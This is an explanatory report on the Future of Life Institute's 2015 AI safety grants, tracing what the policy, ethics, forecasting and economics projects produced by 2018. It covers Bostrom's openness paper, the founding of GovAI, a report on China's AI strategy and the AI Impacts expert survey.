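# The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants for AI policy, economics, ethics and forecasting, and what they produced by 2018

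## How the 2015 competition worked and which non-technical projects it funded

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology and nuclear weapons. In July 2015 FLI, based in Boston, announced 37 grants for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. The money came from the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. FLI describes the competition as the first peer-reviewed grant programme on the subject.

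Most winners were computer scientists working on designing AI systems. Twelve grants went to largely non-technical work on how governments, courts, markets and armies should deal with AI, when advanced AI might arrive, and what ethics its builders should follow. The largest of these, $1.5 million, funded a new joint Oxford and Cambridge research centre.

### The open letter and the money

Five people founded FLI in March 2014, according to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark of Tufts University. Volunteers did nearly all its work. In January 2015 it brought 79 people to Puerto Rico for three days of talks on the future of AI. An open letter followed, calling for more research on making increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", as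 quoted by Open Philanthropy. Research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind signed it, according to FLI's press release *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). Musk cited those signatures when he pledged $10 million: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important".

FLI planned to spend about $6 million of the pledge in a first round and hold back $4 million for whichever areas turned out most promising.

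Open Philanthropy had named AI risk a priority in March 2015 and followed the competition closely, in case good proposals went without money. Its programme officer Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers. They concluded that with $6 million, FLI would have to reject a number of promising projects. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. It settled on $1,186,000 at the review panel's meeting in late June, enough to fund all the proposals the panel considered strongest.

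Open Philanthropy also cited the payment schedule for Musk's money as a reason for its grant. Musk's contribution was capped at $6 million, which FLI had to pay out evenly at $2 million a year for three years. Applicants generally wanted the same sum each year, so any project lasting one or two years would have left part of the later money unspent. The extra grant removed that obstacle. Lempel also helped spread some shorter projects over a longer period so that they could draw on Musk's money.

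Open Philanthropy also valued the competition as the first formal call for proposals in the field, and worried that rejection would discourage talented applicants from pursuing the subject. A year and a half into the projects, it estimated that about eight of the 37 had been below the funding line when it decided to contribute, though FLI might have funded some of them anyway by reducing other grants.

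### The call for proposals

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released its call for proposals on 22 January 2015. It offered project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for small teams working on a focused question for up to three years, and centre grants of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million for founding a research centre on AI policy and forecasting. FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) gives a rough expected split of the money: 50% for computer science, 20% for policy, 15% for law, ethics and economics, and 15% for education. FLI said the actual split would depend on the number and quality of applications.

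Applicants for the policy centre had to address three questions:

- **Which AI policies are worth studying?** Policies could differ in level (global, national or within one organisation), in strictness (binding regulation or industry guidelines) and in target (software, hardware, projects or individuals).
- **How should one judge a policy?** FLI suggested asking whether outsiders could verify compliance, whether anyone could enforce the policy, how far it would reduce risk, whether it would stifle useful technology, how likely anyone was to adopt it and how well it could adapt over time.
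- **Which policies do best by those criteria?** FLI expected this to take up most of the centre's work, and wanted detailed forecasts of how AI development would unfold under different policies.

FLI judged every proposal mainly by its expected positive impact per dollar. Reviewers were to weigh scientific merit, the chance of success multiplied by the importance of succeeding, feasibility, the team's qualifications and the likely reach of the results. A project with a low chance of success could still win funding if success would be important enough. FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI greatly exceeded its 2015 abilities, and wanted projects that ordinary science funders would pass over. It asked applicants to say what they would produce and when, so their results can be compared with their promises.

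In its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), the Future of Life Institute warned against "fishing for money", meaning presenting an existing research programme as safety work. Open Philanthropy wrote in its later review that it had become somewhat more concerned about this practice.

### From 300 applications to 37 grants

Initial proposals were due on 1 March. Project teams submitted a summary of 300 to 500 words and centre teams one of up to 1,000 words, each with a draft budget and a curriculum vitae. According to *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015), almost 300 proposals arrived. Applicants requested a total of $105 million, nearly fifteen times the money available.

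A panel screened the summaries and invited applicants with the better ones to submit full proposals by 17 May. Each full proposal included a research plan of up to 15 pages (20 for a centre), a detailed budget and the names of three referees. Amodei sat on the panel and argued for advancing 11 proposals. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants.

Outside experts, whose names FLI kept confidential, then reviewed the full proposals. A panel of scientists ranked the proposals and adjusted budgets. FLI announced its recommendations on 1 July.

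Some applicants could not tell which topics were eligible, and others worried about who sat on the panel. The call for proposals had given about $100,000 as the minimum for a project, but FLI later told finalists that requests below that amount had a better chance. Open Philanthropy suspected that this pressure to ask for less money, given the length of a full proposal, helped drive away some strong applicants from leading institutions. Ten of the 32 project grants were for less than $100,000.

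The Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid the winners from a donor-advised fund that FLI advised. Such a fund is an account from which the foundation makes grants on a donor's recommendation. Payments were due on 1 September 2015, after checks on the recipients, according to FLI's *Grants Timeline* (2015). One-year grants ended in August 2016 and longer ones in August 2018.

Grantees had to report every year on their research and spending. A committee could then renew, increase, reduce or end the grant. In practice, a three-year grant was a series of one-year grants, and feedback from grantees suggested that this made it harder to plan research and hiring.

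### The twelve non-technical grants

The amounts below come from the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The descriptions of what each project promised to produce come mainly from the project summaries in the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. "Superintelligence" means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field.

| Investigator | Institution | Amount | Promised product |
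|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | University of Oxford, with Cambridge | $1,500,000 | A joint centre to develop AI policies for governments and industry |
| Katja Grace | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $49,310 | Public articles on when and how advanced AI will arrive (AI Impacts) |
| Seth Baum | Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs | $100,000 | A risk analysis of the paths to superintelligence, using fault trees, diagrams of the events that lead to a disaster |
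| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Centre for Effective Altruism, Oxford | $119,670 | A model of which AI safety work is most cost-effective |
| Michael Webb | Stanford University | $76,318 | The best path for taxes and subsidies on the way to a fully automated economy |
| Michael Wellman | University of Michigan | $200,000 | Simulations of trading algorithms, leading to proposals for market rules and monitoring |
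| Moshe Vardi | Rice University | $69,000 | A one-day summit in Washington on AI and work |
| Heather Roff | University of Denver | $136,918 | A study of "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons |
| Peter Asaro | The New School | $116,974 | A book on legal liability for autonomous systems |
| Michael Wooldridge, with Paula Boddington | University of Oxford | $125,000 | The basis for a code of ethics for AI research |
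| Vincent Conitzer | Duke University | $200,000 | An AI system able to make plausible moral judgments |
| Wendell Wallach | Yale, for workshops at the Hastings Center | $180,000 | Three expert workshops, a special report and two public symposia |
| **Total** | | **$2,873,190** | |

These twelve projects received about 43% of the $6,704,830 recommended across all 37 grants. The planned shares for policy and for law, ethics and economics totaled 35%. Part of the difference arises because FLI awarded Vardi's and Wallach's grants as conference and education grants, and without them the figure is 39%.

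The centre explains the rest, because it received 22% of the recommended total (23% of the $6.5 million that FLI later reported awarding), more than the whole planned share for policy. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial* (2015) names the two partners as Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Policy received 26% of the total if the three forecasting projects of Grace, Baum and Cotton-Barratt are also counted as policy. Law, ethics and economics received 13%, a little under plan. Education and conferences received 7%, less than half of what FLI had expected, and computer science received 54%.

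The eleven smaller grants averaged about $125,000 each, often for two or three years of work. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, expected FLI's $49,310 and $8,700 from FHI to pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

The border of the non-technical group is open to argument. Several grants with an ethical or economic theme fall outside it because their main products were algorithms or formal models:

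- Francesca Rossi (University of Padova, $275,000) worked on ethical principles in decision-support software.
- Daniel Weld (University of Washington, $200,000) planned algorithms that respect ethical constraints.
- David Parkes (Harvard, $200,000) applied the economic theory of incentives to groups of interacting AI systems.
- Adrian Weller (Cambridge, $50,000) studied AI agents that police other agents.
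- Bart Selman (Cornell, $24,950) used the theory of computational complexity to estimate how fast AI could pass human level.

Adding these five would raise the non-technical share to 54%. Two education grants, to Anna Salamon ($111,757) and Jacob Steinhardt ($88,050), paid for training students, not for research on policy or ethics. Conitzer's project could be counted as technical or non-technical, because it aimed to build a working system but began with moral philosophy and surveys of how people make moral judgments. Open Philanthropy used a much narrower category, counting only six "policy- and strategy-related" projects, which it did not name. It thought it probably would not have funded those six itself, though it had not studied them in depth.

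### Why the totals differ

FLI has given the size of the round as "about $7 million", $7.1 million and $6.5 million. The first figure was the planned total on 1 July 2015, when Tegmark described teams as "recommended for funding" and wrote that FLI would award the money over three years. That figure is close to the $7,186,000 available from Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's contribution. FLI's annual report gives $7.1 million as the amount awarded, but the grants in its table add up to $6.7 million. FLI's current page for the completed programme gives $6.5 million.

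FLI does not explain the gap. The final payments may have fallen short of the recommendations, since the renewal rules let a committee reduce or stop a grant after any annual report. FLI's announcement *$11M AI safety research program launched* gives a still larger figure, which evidently counts Musk's full $10 million plus Open Philanthropy's money.

### Conflicts of interest

At least two recipients, Rossi and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, have sat on FLI's Scientific Advisory Board. A 2022 version of the Wikipedia article lists them both as members, along with Musk. FLI's annual report already refers to Russell as "FLI's Stuart Russell" in 2015, but it is less clear when Rossi joined. Both led technical projects, and Russell's $342,727 was the largest project grant.

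The non-technical money had a closer tie to the organisers. Daniel Dewey, who was heavily involved in running the competition, was then a research fellow at FHI, the lead recipient of the $1.5 million centre grant. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that helped create Open Philanthropy, disclosed this in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). It describes Dewey's role as administrative and does not say that it included judging proposals. GiveWell also disclosed that Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision to add money, was a research associate at FHI and a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, Cotton-Barratt's institution.

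FLI's published safeguards were outside reviewers and a limit of one full proposal for each "closely associated group of applicants". The limit cannot have applied to whole institutions, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute won two grants. Neither the call nor the F.A.Q. required reviewers or organisers to step aside when a colleague applied. Confidentiality may have protected reviewers from pressure, but it also prevents outsiders from checking their ties. Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended the final meeting, thought that the panel had consistently decided on quality and had not favoured people already in the AI safety field. However, Open Philanthropy was a co-funder and had its own ties to several applicants.

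### Crediting results to grants

An output counts as the product of a grant only if FLI lists it among that grant's results or the work itself acknowledges the funding. An investigator's name on the work is not enough, because most of these researchers had other projects and other funders. For instance, FHI funded AI Impacts until FLI's grant began in September 2015.

Affiliations are an equally poor guide. FLI's table of grants lists Roff at the University of Denver, while *AI Researcher Heather Roff* (Kumar, 2016) gives Oxford. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing paper for diplomats at a UN weapons meeting, can still be linked to FLI because its acknowledgement credits an FLI grant to a third university, Arizona State, in partnership with the organisation Article 36.

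FLI's own list has 43 numbered publications, arranged by author rather than by grant. Open Philanthropy repeated that number as a count of peer-reviewed papers, but the list includes working papers and technical reports, one of them dated 2013, two years before the competition. The list ends with work from 2016 and papers then about to appear, while the longer grants ran until August 2018. For most of the last two years, the only evidence is what the researchers wrote in their acknowledgements.

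## The Oxford–Cambridge centre for AI strategy

The $1.5 million centre was meant to develop policies for superintelligence before anyone could build it. Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* that its founders promised to "formulate, analyze, and test policy and regulatory approaches" for governments and industry. The founders argued that dangerous technologies such as nuclear fission had often arrived before policies to govern them, and that safety strategies for AI might take decades to put in place.

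By the end of 2018, the Strategic AI Research Centre (SAIRC) had produced a detailed analysis of openness in AI development, a draft history of the atomic bomb and a growing research programme on AI governance, but no policies that its researchers considered ready for governments to adopt.

### Money and staff

FHI and CSER shared the grant, worth about £1 million, but the announcements by the University of Oxford and CSER do not give the split.

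FHI researchers received $1.8 million from FLI's 2015 round, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), a history that Anders Sandberg, a long-serving FHI researcher, wrote after the institute closed. Besides the centre grant, they won two others, to Owen Cotton-Barratt and Owain Evans, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015). Even if Evans's grant was as large as the biggest project grant in the round, at least $1.3 million of Sandberg's total must have come from the centre grant. Either Cambridge's share was small, or Sandberg counted the whole grant as FHI's.

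The staff records are just as limited. Bostrom directed the centre, and FLI's page lists nine other people who worked on its papers and projects, but not whose salaries the grant paid. Some already had experience in the subject, such as Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on AI safety at FHI since 2011. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) says that CSER, at Cambridge, planned to hire a postdoctoral researcher in AI policy in spring 2016, but does not say which funder would pay.

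### Bostrom's paper on openness

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016), the centre's main policy paper, examined whether AI developers should share more of their work. Bostrom wrote it a few months after Musk and others announced OpenAI, a laboratory that made openness part of its brand. He used "openness" mainly to mean publishing algorithms and scientific ideas freely and releasing all relevant source code as soon as practicable.

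Bostrom expected sharing to do modest good in the short term. Releasing code for free would spread existing techniques faster, since any number of people can use the same code at almost no extra cost, but developers already published so much that the gain would be small.

Over a longer period, sharing also affects how much firms invest. A firm that cannot keep its ideas to itself earns less from them and may spend less on research. But research would still keep its staff skilled enough to use other people's ideas, let it profit from a brief head start, and help it attract talented researchers who want to publish. Bostrom concluded that a rule pushing every developer towards openness could speed up or slow down progress, while a single laboratory that chose to share more would probably speed it up. He thought faster progress would do more good than harm in the near and medium term. For example,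 automated vehicles could eventually prevent most road deaths, then estimated at 1.2 million a year.

The long-term analysis deals with two problems. The control problem is how to make a highly advanced AI system do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who control such a system to use it for the common good.

If openness brought superintelligence sooner, more people now alive might live to benefit from it. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so even a short delay matters. But an earlier arrival would also leave less time to solve the control problem. Safety researchers would probably share their work anyway, so extra openness would help them less than it would help other AI researchers. Bostrom gave these effects little weight because he expected openness to change the speed of development only modestly.

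Bostrom worried more that openness would narrow the gap between competitors. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them will be close to the front. A leader may then be unable to pause for safety work without losing the lead.

Suppose a careful developer is two years ahead of its nearest rival. Once its system works, it needs six months (Bostrom's figure) to build and test the controls. It can pause to do this and still be 18 months ahead. If shared code and ideas cut its lead to three months, a rival that skips the controls will catch up halfway through the pause.

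A larger field also makes it harder for everyone to agree to wait. If each of ten rivals independently had a 10% chance of going ahead without controls, the chance that at least one would do so would be 65%. Close competition would discourage controls that reduce performance. A developer with a large lead could accept a safe system that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, at least until it found a better method. In a close race, it could lose its lead by doing so.

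### Objections to Bostrom's argument

The usual argument for openness is that secrecy could give a few people enormous power. Musk said the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". In *Clopen AI*, FLI co-founder Krakovna (2016) considered the fear of concentrated power justified.

Bostrom agreed that openness would make a monopoly less likely, but doubted that a world with many AI systems would be safe. Homo sapiens were numerous and competed with one another, but this did not protect the other human species that once lived alongside them. Laboratories that shared code might also build similar systems with the same flaw. And if some future technology made destruction easy and defence difficult, having more independent powers would make disaster harder to prevent.

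Openness could even help a small group win. Bostrom illustrated this with a deliberately simple model in which advanced AI requires *k* key ideas and each researcher finds each idea at a rate of *r* per year. After *y* years, a group of *n* researchers working in secret has found all of them with probability (1 − e^(−*rny*))^*k*. If *ry* is 0.1, a lone researcher has about a 10% chance of finding any one idea. A group of ten is about 7 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher if AI requires one idea, and about 290 times as likely if it requires three. Open publication removes most of the larger group's advantage, because a small team then needs to find only the last idea. This matters if the world already has enough computing power and lacks only the right algorithm.

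Bostrom's paper raised an objection about timing that is harder to answer. The danger comes from a close race at the end, but if superintelligence was still far off, anything published in 2016 would have spread widely by then anyway. Laboratories could therefore share their work early and become secretive later. Bostrom replied that this plan gives up one of the main benefits of openness, because a laboratory that can stop sharing whenever it likes cannot credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Even so, Bostrom accepted that openness is less risky in the early stages.

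Bostrom also saw a safety benefit in involving outsiders, because developers can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities, which they can test. He therefore recommended partial openness, in which developers share safety techniques, state their goals, and let outside researchers contribute to safety work where this does not reveal too much.

Bostrom identified what one would need to know to settle the question but did not estimate any of it, including how far openness narrows a lead and how likely it is that safety will require a pause. He called his conclusions tentative.

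FLI lists the paper first among the centre's publications, so it counts as a product of the grant. The acknowledgements alone would not show this. The version published in *Global Policy* in 2017 describes Bostrom as SAIRC's director, but a funding note added in 2019 credits only the European Research Council.

### Workshops and the history of the atomic bomb

FLI lists two workshops under the grant. *The Control Problem of AI*, held in Oxford in May 2016, covered technical safety, geopolitical strategy and the role of governments. Participants also discussed whether countries could develop advanced AI together, as they had built the International Space Station. For *Policies for Responsible AI Development*, researchers met at FHI to classify risks and discuss international governance and surveillance. FLI does not list a report from either workshop.

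The centre's two other listed publications were a technical paper on AI agents that people can safely interrupt and a draft by the FHI philosopher Toby Ord, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. FLI said in 2016 that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had accepted Ord's paper, but it does not seem to have appeared there. GovAI published a report with the same title in 2022. Colleagues knew the work before then. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) credit Ord with examining the period before the one covered in their own study, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which is about the failed 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy.

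In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) uses the bomb as a case study because five major powers tried to build one during the Second World War, and their results can be compared. A diagram separates the steps that every programme needed from those that had alternatives, and grades each by difficulty. The idea of a chain reaction turned out to be easy to come up with. The physicist Leo Szilard had it in 1933 and kept it secret. After the news that the uranium atom had been split became public in January 1939, three other physicists reached the same idea independently within about a week. Szilard asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in France not to publish, but they published anyway.

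Political support was much harder to get. The head of the American programme filed away a crucial British report without showing it to the scientists. Once the government made the bomb a priority, it spent more than a hundred times as much in three years as it had in the previous three.

The first example is directly relevant to Bostrom's question because it suggests that secrecy gains little time when several teams are close to the same idea. Ord warned against relying too heavily on the comparison, since AI is not a weapon and companies may play a larger part in its development. The 2022 report does not acknowledge FLI, but FLI's listing of the draft connects it to the grant.

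### How the centre became GovAI

The Governance of AI Program (GovAI) grew out of a collaboration between the centre and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale. In 2016 FLI listed two joint projects with Dafoe among the centre's continuing work. One was a paper with Bostrom on what people should want from advanced AI, and the other was a "Global Politics of AI Research Group" that Carrick Flynn was helping Dafoe set up. In a 2017 talk, Dafoe called for urgent research on AI "grand strategy", arguing that superhuman AI would probably arrive within decades and could destabilise international politics.

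Dafoe joined FHI that year to establish GovAI, which later became the institute's largest team. In an article that FLI added to the centre's page in about 2018, Kumar describes GovAI as the main research programme that evolved from SAIRC. Bostrom and Dafoe directed it together.

Dafoe's 2018 research agenda divides the subject into three parts, which Kumar summarises from a podcast interview:

- **The technical landscape** is about where AI research is heading, which paths its development could plausibly take and how each would affect the task of governing it.
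- **AI politics** is about what happens when companies, governments and other groups pursue their own interests, what risks result and how to reduce them.
- **AI governance** is about what a good system for governing advanced AI would look like and what values it should serve.

A race between two countries shows how the parts fit together. Technical research can indicate how easily one country could catch up with the other, and political research can indicate whether they are likely to cut corners on safety. Governance researchers can then study what agreement would serve both.

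GovAI's projects in 2018 included modelling technology races, mapping the world's AI talent and hardware, and studying how private companies would deal with governments. Dafoe also co-wrote a survey of AI researchers with the AI Impacts project.

### China's AI strategy

GovAI's most substantial report by the end of 2018 was on China. For *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) translated Chinese policy documents, compared statistics on China and other countries, and spoke to people who had advised Chinese companies and institutions. Ding set out to correct four common beliefs.

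Ding found that China's AI policy began before the national plan of July 2017. Local governments and companies had already started planning, and much of the national plan came from older science programmes. Ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments were all pursuing their own interests, rather than being wholly controlled by Beijing. Ding also found that Chinese writers discussed AI safety and ethics, though with little contact with Western institutions. None of FLI's 37 grants, for example, had paid for research at a Chinese institution.

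The fourth belief was that China was winning an AI race. Ding tested it with an "AI Potential Index", which estimates a country's share of the world's AI capability. The index averages four scores, each based on one or more measures:

| Part of the index | Measures | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Share of semiconductor production and of funding for makers of reprogrammable chips | 5.8% | 46.2% |
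| Data | Share of mobile phone users | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research | Share of AI experts and of presentations at a leading conference | 16.8% | 37.3% |
| Business | Share of AI companies, of investment in them and of startup funding | 25.9% | 41.1% |
| **Overall index** | Average of the four scores | **17** | **33** |

China thus scored about half as much as the United States and led only in data. Some Chinese executives argued that data mattered most. Ding calculated that China would match the United States only if data counted for over four times as much as each of the other parts. Calculated from the published scores, the threshold is about 5.2 times.

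Ding called the index a first estimate, and its measures are crude. The number of mobile phone users is a poor measure of how useful a country's data is, and the business score depends partly on China's share of world funding for AI startups, which jumped from 11.3% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. The index is better evidence that China trailed in most areas than that it had exactly half of America's capability.

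The report's link to the grant is weaker than that of Bostrom's paper. FLI discusses the report in the article on the centre's page but leaves it out of the list of publications, and Ding does not name a funder in the acknowledgements.

### Criteria for policy, but few policies

The paper that Bostrom and Dafoe had begun by 2016 has a clearer link to FLI. Flynn joined them as a co-author, and they called the first version *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*. A 2018 version, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, acknowledges grants from FLI and the European Research Council.

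They asked how the prospect of superintelligence should change the priorities of people who start from different values, without trying to settle which political values are right. They called this a "vector field" approach because it gives a direction of change from each starting point. For example, if a person now gives economic equality a weight of *X*, they would ask what weight that person should give it in a world with superintelligence.

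Their answers fall under four headings: efficiency, allocation, population and process. Under efficiency, they argued that governments should put unusual weight on preventing failures of international cooperation. Developers racing to be first might cut safety research, refuse to wait for tests and avoid controls that slowed their systems. Bostrom and his co-authors recommended more study of global governance and more practice at solving existing international problems, but left concrete policies to later work.

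Researchers at FHI, CSER and other institutions jointly wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), another well-known publication from this period. FLI's page does not list it, so crediting it to the grant would require other evidence, such as an acknowledgement in the report itself.

In 2018, GovAI researcher Jade Leung told FLI, "We don't have sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term", citing the great uncertainty about the problem. Much of the team's work was still defining the questions, and it wanted to do more basic analysis before advising governments. Leung also said the field needed many more researchers. Dafoe expected the research community to be much larger within two years, but said the team was still working out which problems were most important and tractable.

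These are reasonable grounds for caution, since bad advice could have done harm. But FLI had expected the centre to spend most of its effort finding out which policies did best. Three years later, the team had made real progress on the criteria for judging policies but had hardly begun comparing the policies themselves.

### Money from other funders

Two other large grants are easy to confuse with FLI's. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, gave Cambridge £10 million over ten years for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, described the centre as a separate institution that would work with SAIRC. The grant was about ten times as large as FLI's, and the centre had a broader remit that included near-term issues such as autonomous weapons. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into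 impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) names FHI as a partner. FLI's page lists Cambridge's work to set up the new centre among SAIRC's projects, but the Leverhulme Trust paid for the centre.

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant to FHI of £1,620,452, then worth almost $2 million. FHI planned to put £1 million into its reserves and spend most of the rest on junior staff. The grant also covered hiring a biosecurity researcher. Open Philanthropy praised Bostrom's originality, but noted that FHI had little experience of policy analysis and that its junior researchers worked with little supervision.

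FHI could use this money across its research, and it also had a €2 million European Research Council grant. GovAI therefore began in an institute with several funders. FLI's grant helped start the work that GovAI grew out of, but no public accounts show how much of GovAI's budget came from FLI.

GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising and then declined to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff.

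## Forecasting AI and studying its economic effects

Six of the smaller grants, worth about $614,000 together, funded work on when advanced AI will arrive, what could go wrong and how it will change the economy. The smallest, to Katja Grace's AI Impacts project, helped pay for a survey of AI researchers. At least 20 news outlets, blogs and industry sites covered the survey, according to AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI*.

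### Comparing the brain with supercomputers

FLI's grant paid for a year of part-time research, during which Grace planned to continue existing work comparing the brain with computers and looking for sudden jumps in the history of technology.

Earlier researchers had compared brains and computers by how many calculations they perform. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) instead compares how fast they move information. Moving data often takes more of a large computer's resources than calculating does, and the brain uses a good deal of its energy to send signals between neurons. These signals are also easier to count than the brain's calculations, because nobody knows in detail how the brain represents those calculations.

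The unit is traversed edges per second (TEPS). In the standard test, a computer searches a huge random network of points joined by links, or edges, and its score is the number of links it follows each second. In the brain, the neurons are the points and the synapses are the links, so:

TEPS of the brain = number of synapses × average signals per synapse per second

The brain has roughly 180 to 320 trillion synapses. AI Impacts' estimate of 18 to 640 trillion TEPS corresponds to between one signal every ten seconds and two per second at each synapse. The best supercomputer score at the time was 23 trillion TEPS. If communication limits the performance of both brains and computers, the best hardware of 2015 could already match a brain, or at worst had about a thirtieth of its capacity.

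Matching the brain would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts guessed that the price was falling tenfold every four years. At that rate, it would reach $100 an hour, comparable to a well-paid worker's wage, between about 2022 and 2028.

The comparison ignores everything that happens inside a neuron and assumes that following one link in the test equals sending one nerve signal. It also concerns only hardware, but a computer as powerful as a brain would still need the right software. NVIDIA has since reported a score of 410 trillion on a cluster of 8,192 of its chips, in the upper part of the brain's estimated range.

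AI Impacts published the estimate on 6 May 2015, four months before FLI's money was due, so it is not a product of the grant.

### Measuring sudden jumps in technology

Some people expect AI to improve very suddenly because a new algorithm needs no factories, one good idea might make a large difference, and AI systems might speed up research on their own successors. Grace (2015) argued that the likelihood of a jump was worth investigating because it affects which other evidence matters. Forecasters can extrapolate from current trends if progress is gradual, but those trends give little warning of an abrupt change.

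AI Impacts looked for jumps, or discontinuities, in other technologies. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

Nuclear weapons were the largest case. The measure is the power of an explosive relative to the same weight of TNT:

1. In the 1,100 years before nuclear weapons, this figure doubled less than twice. Two doublings in 1,100 years would be one every 550 years.
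2. With the first nuclear weapons, it doubled more than eleven times at once.
3. Eleven doublings at the old rate would have taken 11 × 550 = 6,050 years, or about 6,000 years of progress in one step.

The calculation assumes that earlier progress was exponential, with each doubling taking about the same time. A later version, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, gives an estimate of about 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 years if earlier progress was linear.

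The choice of measure matters more, because nuclear weapons were far more powerful for their weight than earlier explosives but not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power. AI Impacts estimated that TNT cost about $10,500 per ton in 1920, in 2014 dollars. An extra nuclear bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 with development costs included. These figures are rough, and the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. Even so, someone tracking the price of explosive power might have seen no jump.

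High-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, were the next most striking case. The highest temperature at which any known material could do this rose from 4 kelvin in 1911 to about 30 in the 1980s. Researchers discovered a new class of ceramics in 1986, and within seven years the record was 130 kelvin. Grace first estimated that this jump equaled about 150 years of progress, but *AI Researcher Katja Grace* (Kumar, 2016) quotes her as saying it was close to 100.

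Most of the other technologies that Grace studied had no discontinuity, or jumped by only 10 to 30 years. She concluded that big jumps are "fairly rare, so that should not be the default expectation". AI Impacts also offered Discover readers and others $50 to $500 for examples of jumps. The search found so few large jumps that it is some evidence they are rare, although a list made by searching for jumps cannot show how often they happen.

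The nuclear example dates from January 2015, so it also came before the grant. The wider investigation continued during the grant year and afterwards, with its last substantial update in April 2020, according to AI Impacts' *AI Timelines*.

### The survey of AI researchers

The clearest product of the grant is a survey by Grace, John Salvatier, Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. They contacted all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the survey ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016. In an article for FLI, Kumar calls it a 2015 survey, perhaps because the conferences took place that year.

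The paper acknowledges support from three funders, FHI, FLI and the Open Philanthropy Project, but does not state how much each gave. This acknowledgement is enough to count the survey as a product of the grant, but FLI cannot take sole credit for it.

Most respondents estimated when the world would have "high-level machine intelligence", which Grace and colleagues defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Each person gave three estimates, such as the years by which they thought the chance of this would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

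The average forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years (by 2061) and a 10% chance within nine years. It gave a 50% chance of full automation of labor within 122 years.

This gap of more than 75 years is hard to justify. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2016) also shows a gap without averaging the curves. Among people who named a year, the simple median was 40 years for high-level machine intelligence and 90 years for full automation.

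The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before estimating when all occupations could be automated, respondents considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties they overlooked when asked about "every task".

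The form of the question also affected the answers. Respondents who were asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence typically said in 40 years, but those who were asked how likely it was to exist in 40 years typically said 30%. Respondents who took their first degrees in Asia gave an average forecast of 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took theirs in North America.

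Respondents also estimated when AI would match or surpass people at particular tasks and jobs. The dates for a 50% chance were:

| Task or job | Year |
|---|---|
| Translating languages | 2024 |
| Writing a high-school essay | 2026 |
| Driving a truck | 2027 |
| Working in retail | 2031 |
| Writing a bestselling book | 2049 |
| Working as a surgeon | 2053 |
| Proving publishable mathematical theorems | 2059 |

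The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). About 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to reducing the risks of AI, and about 12% wanted less.

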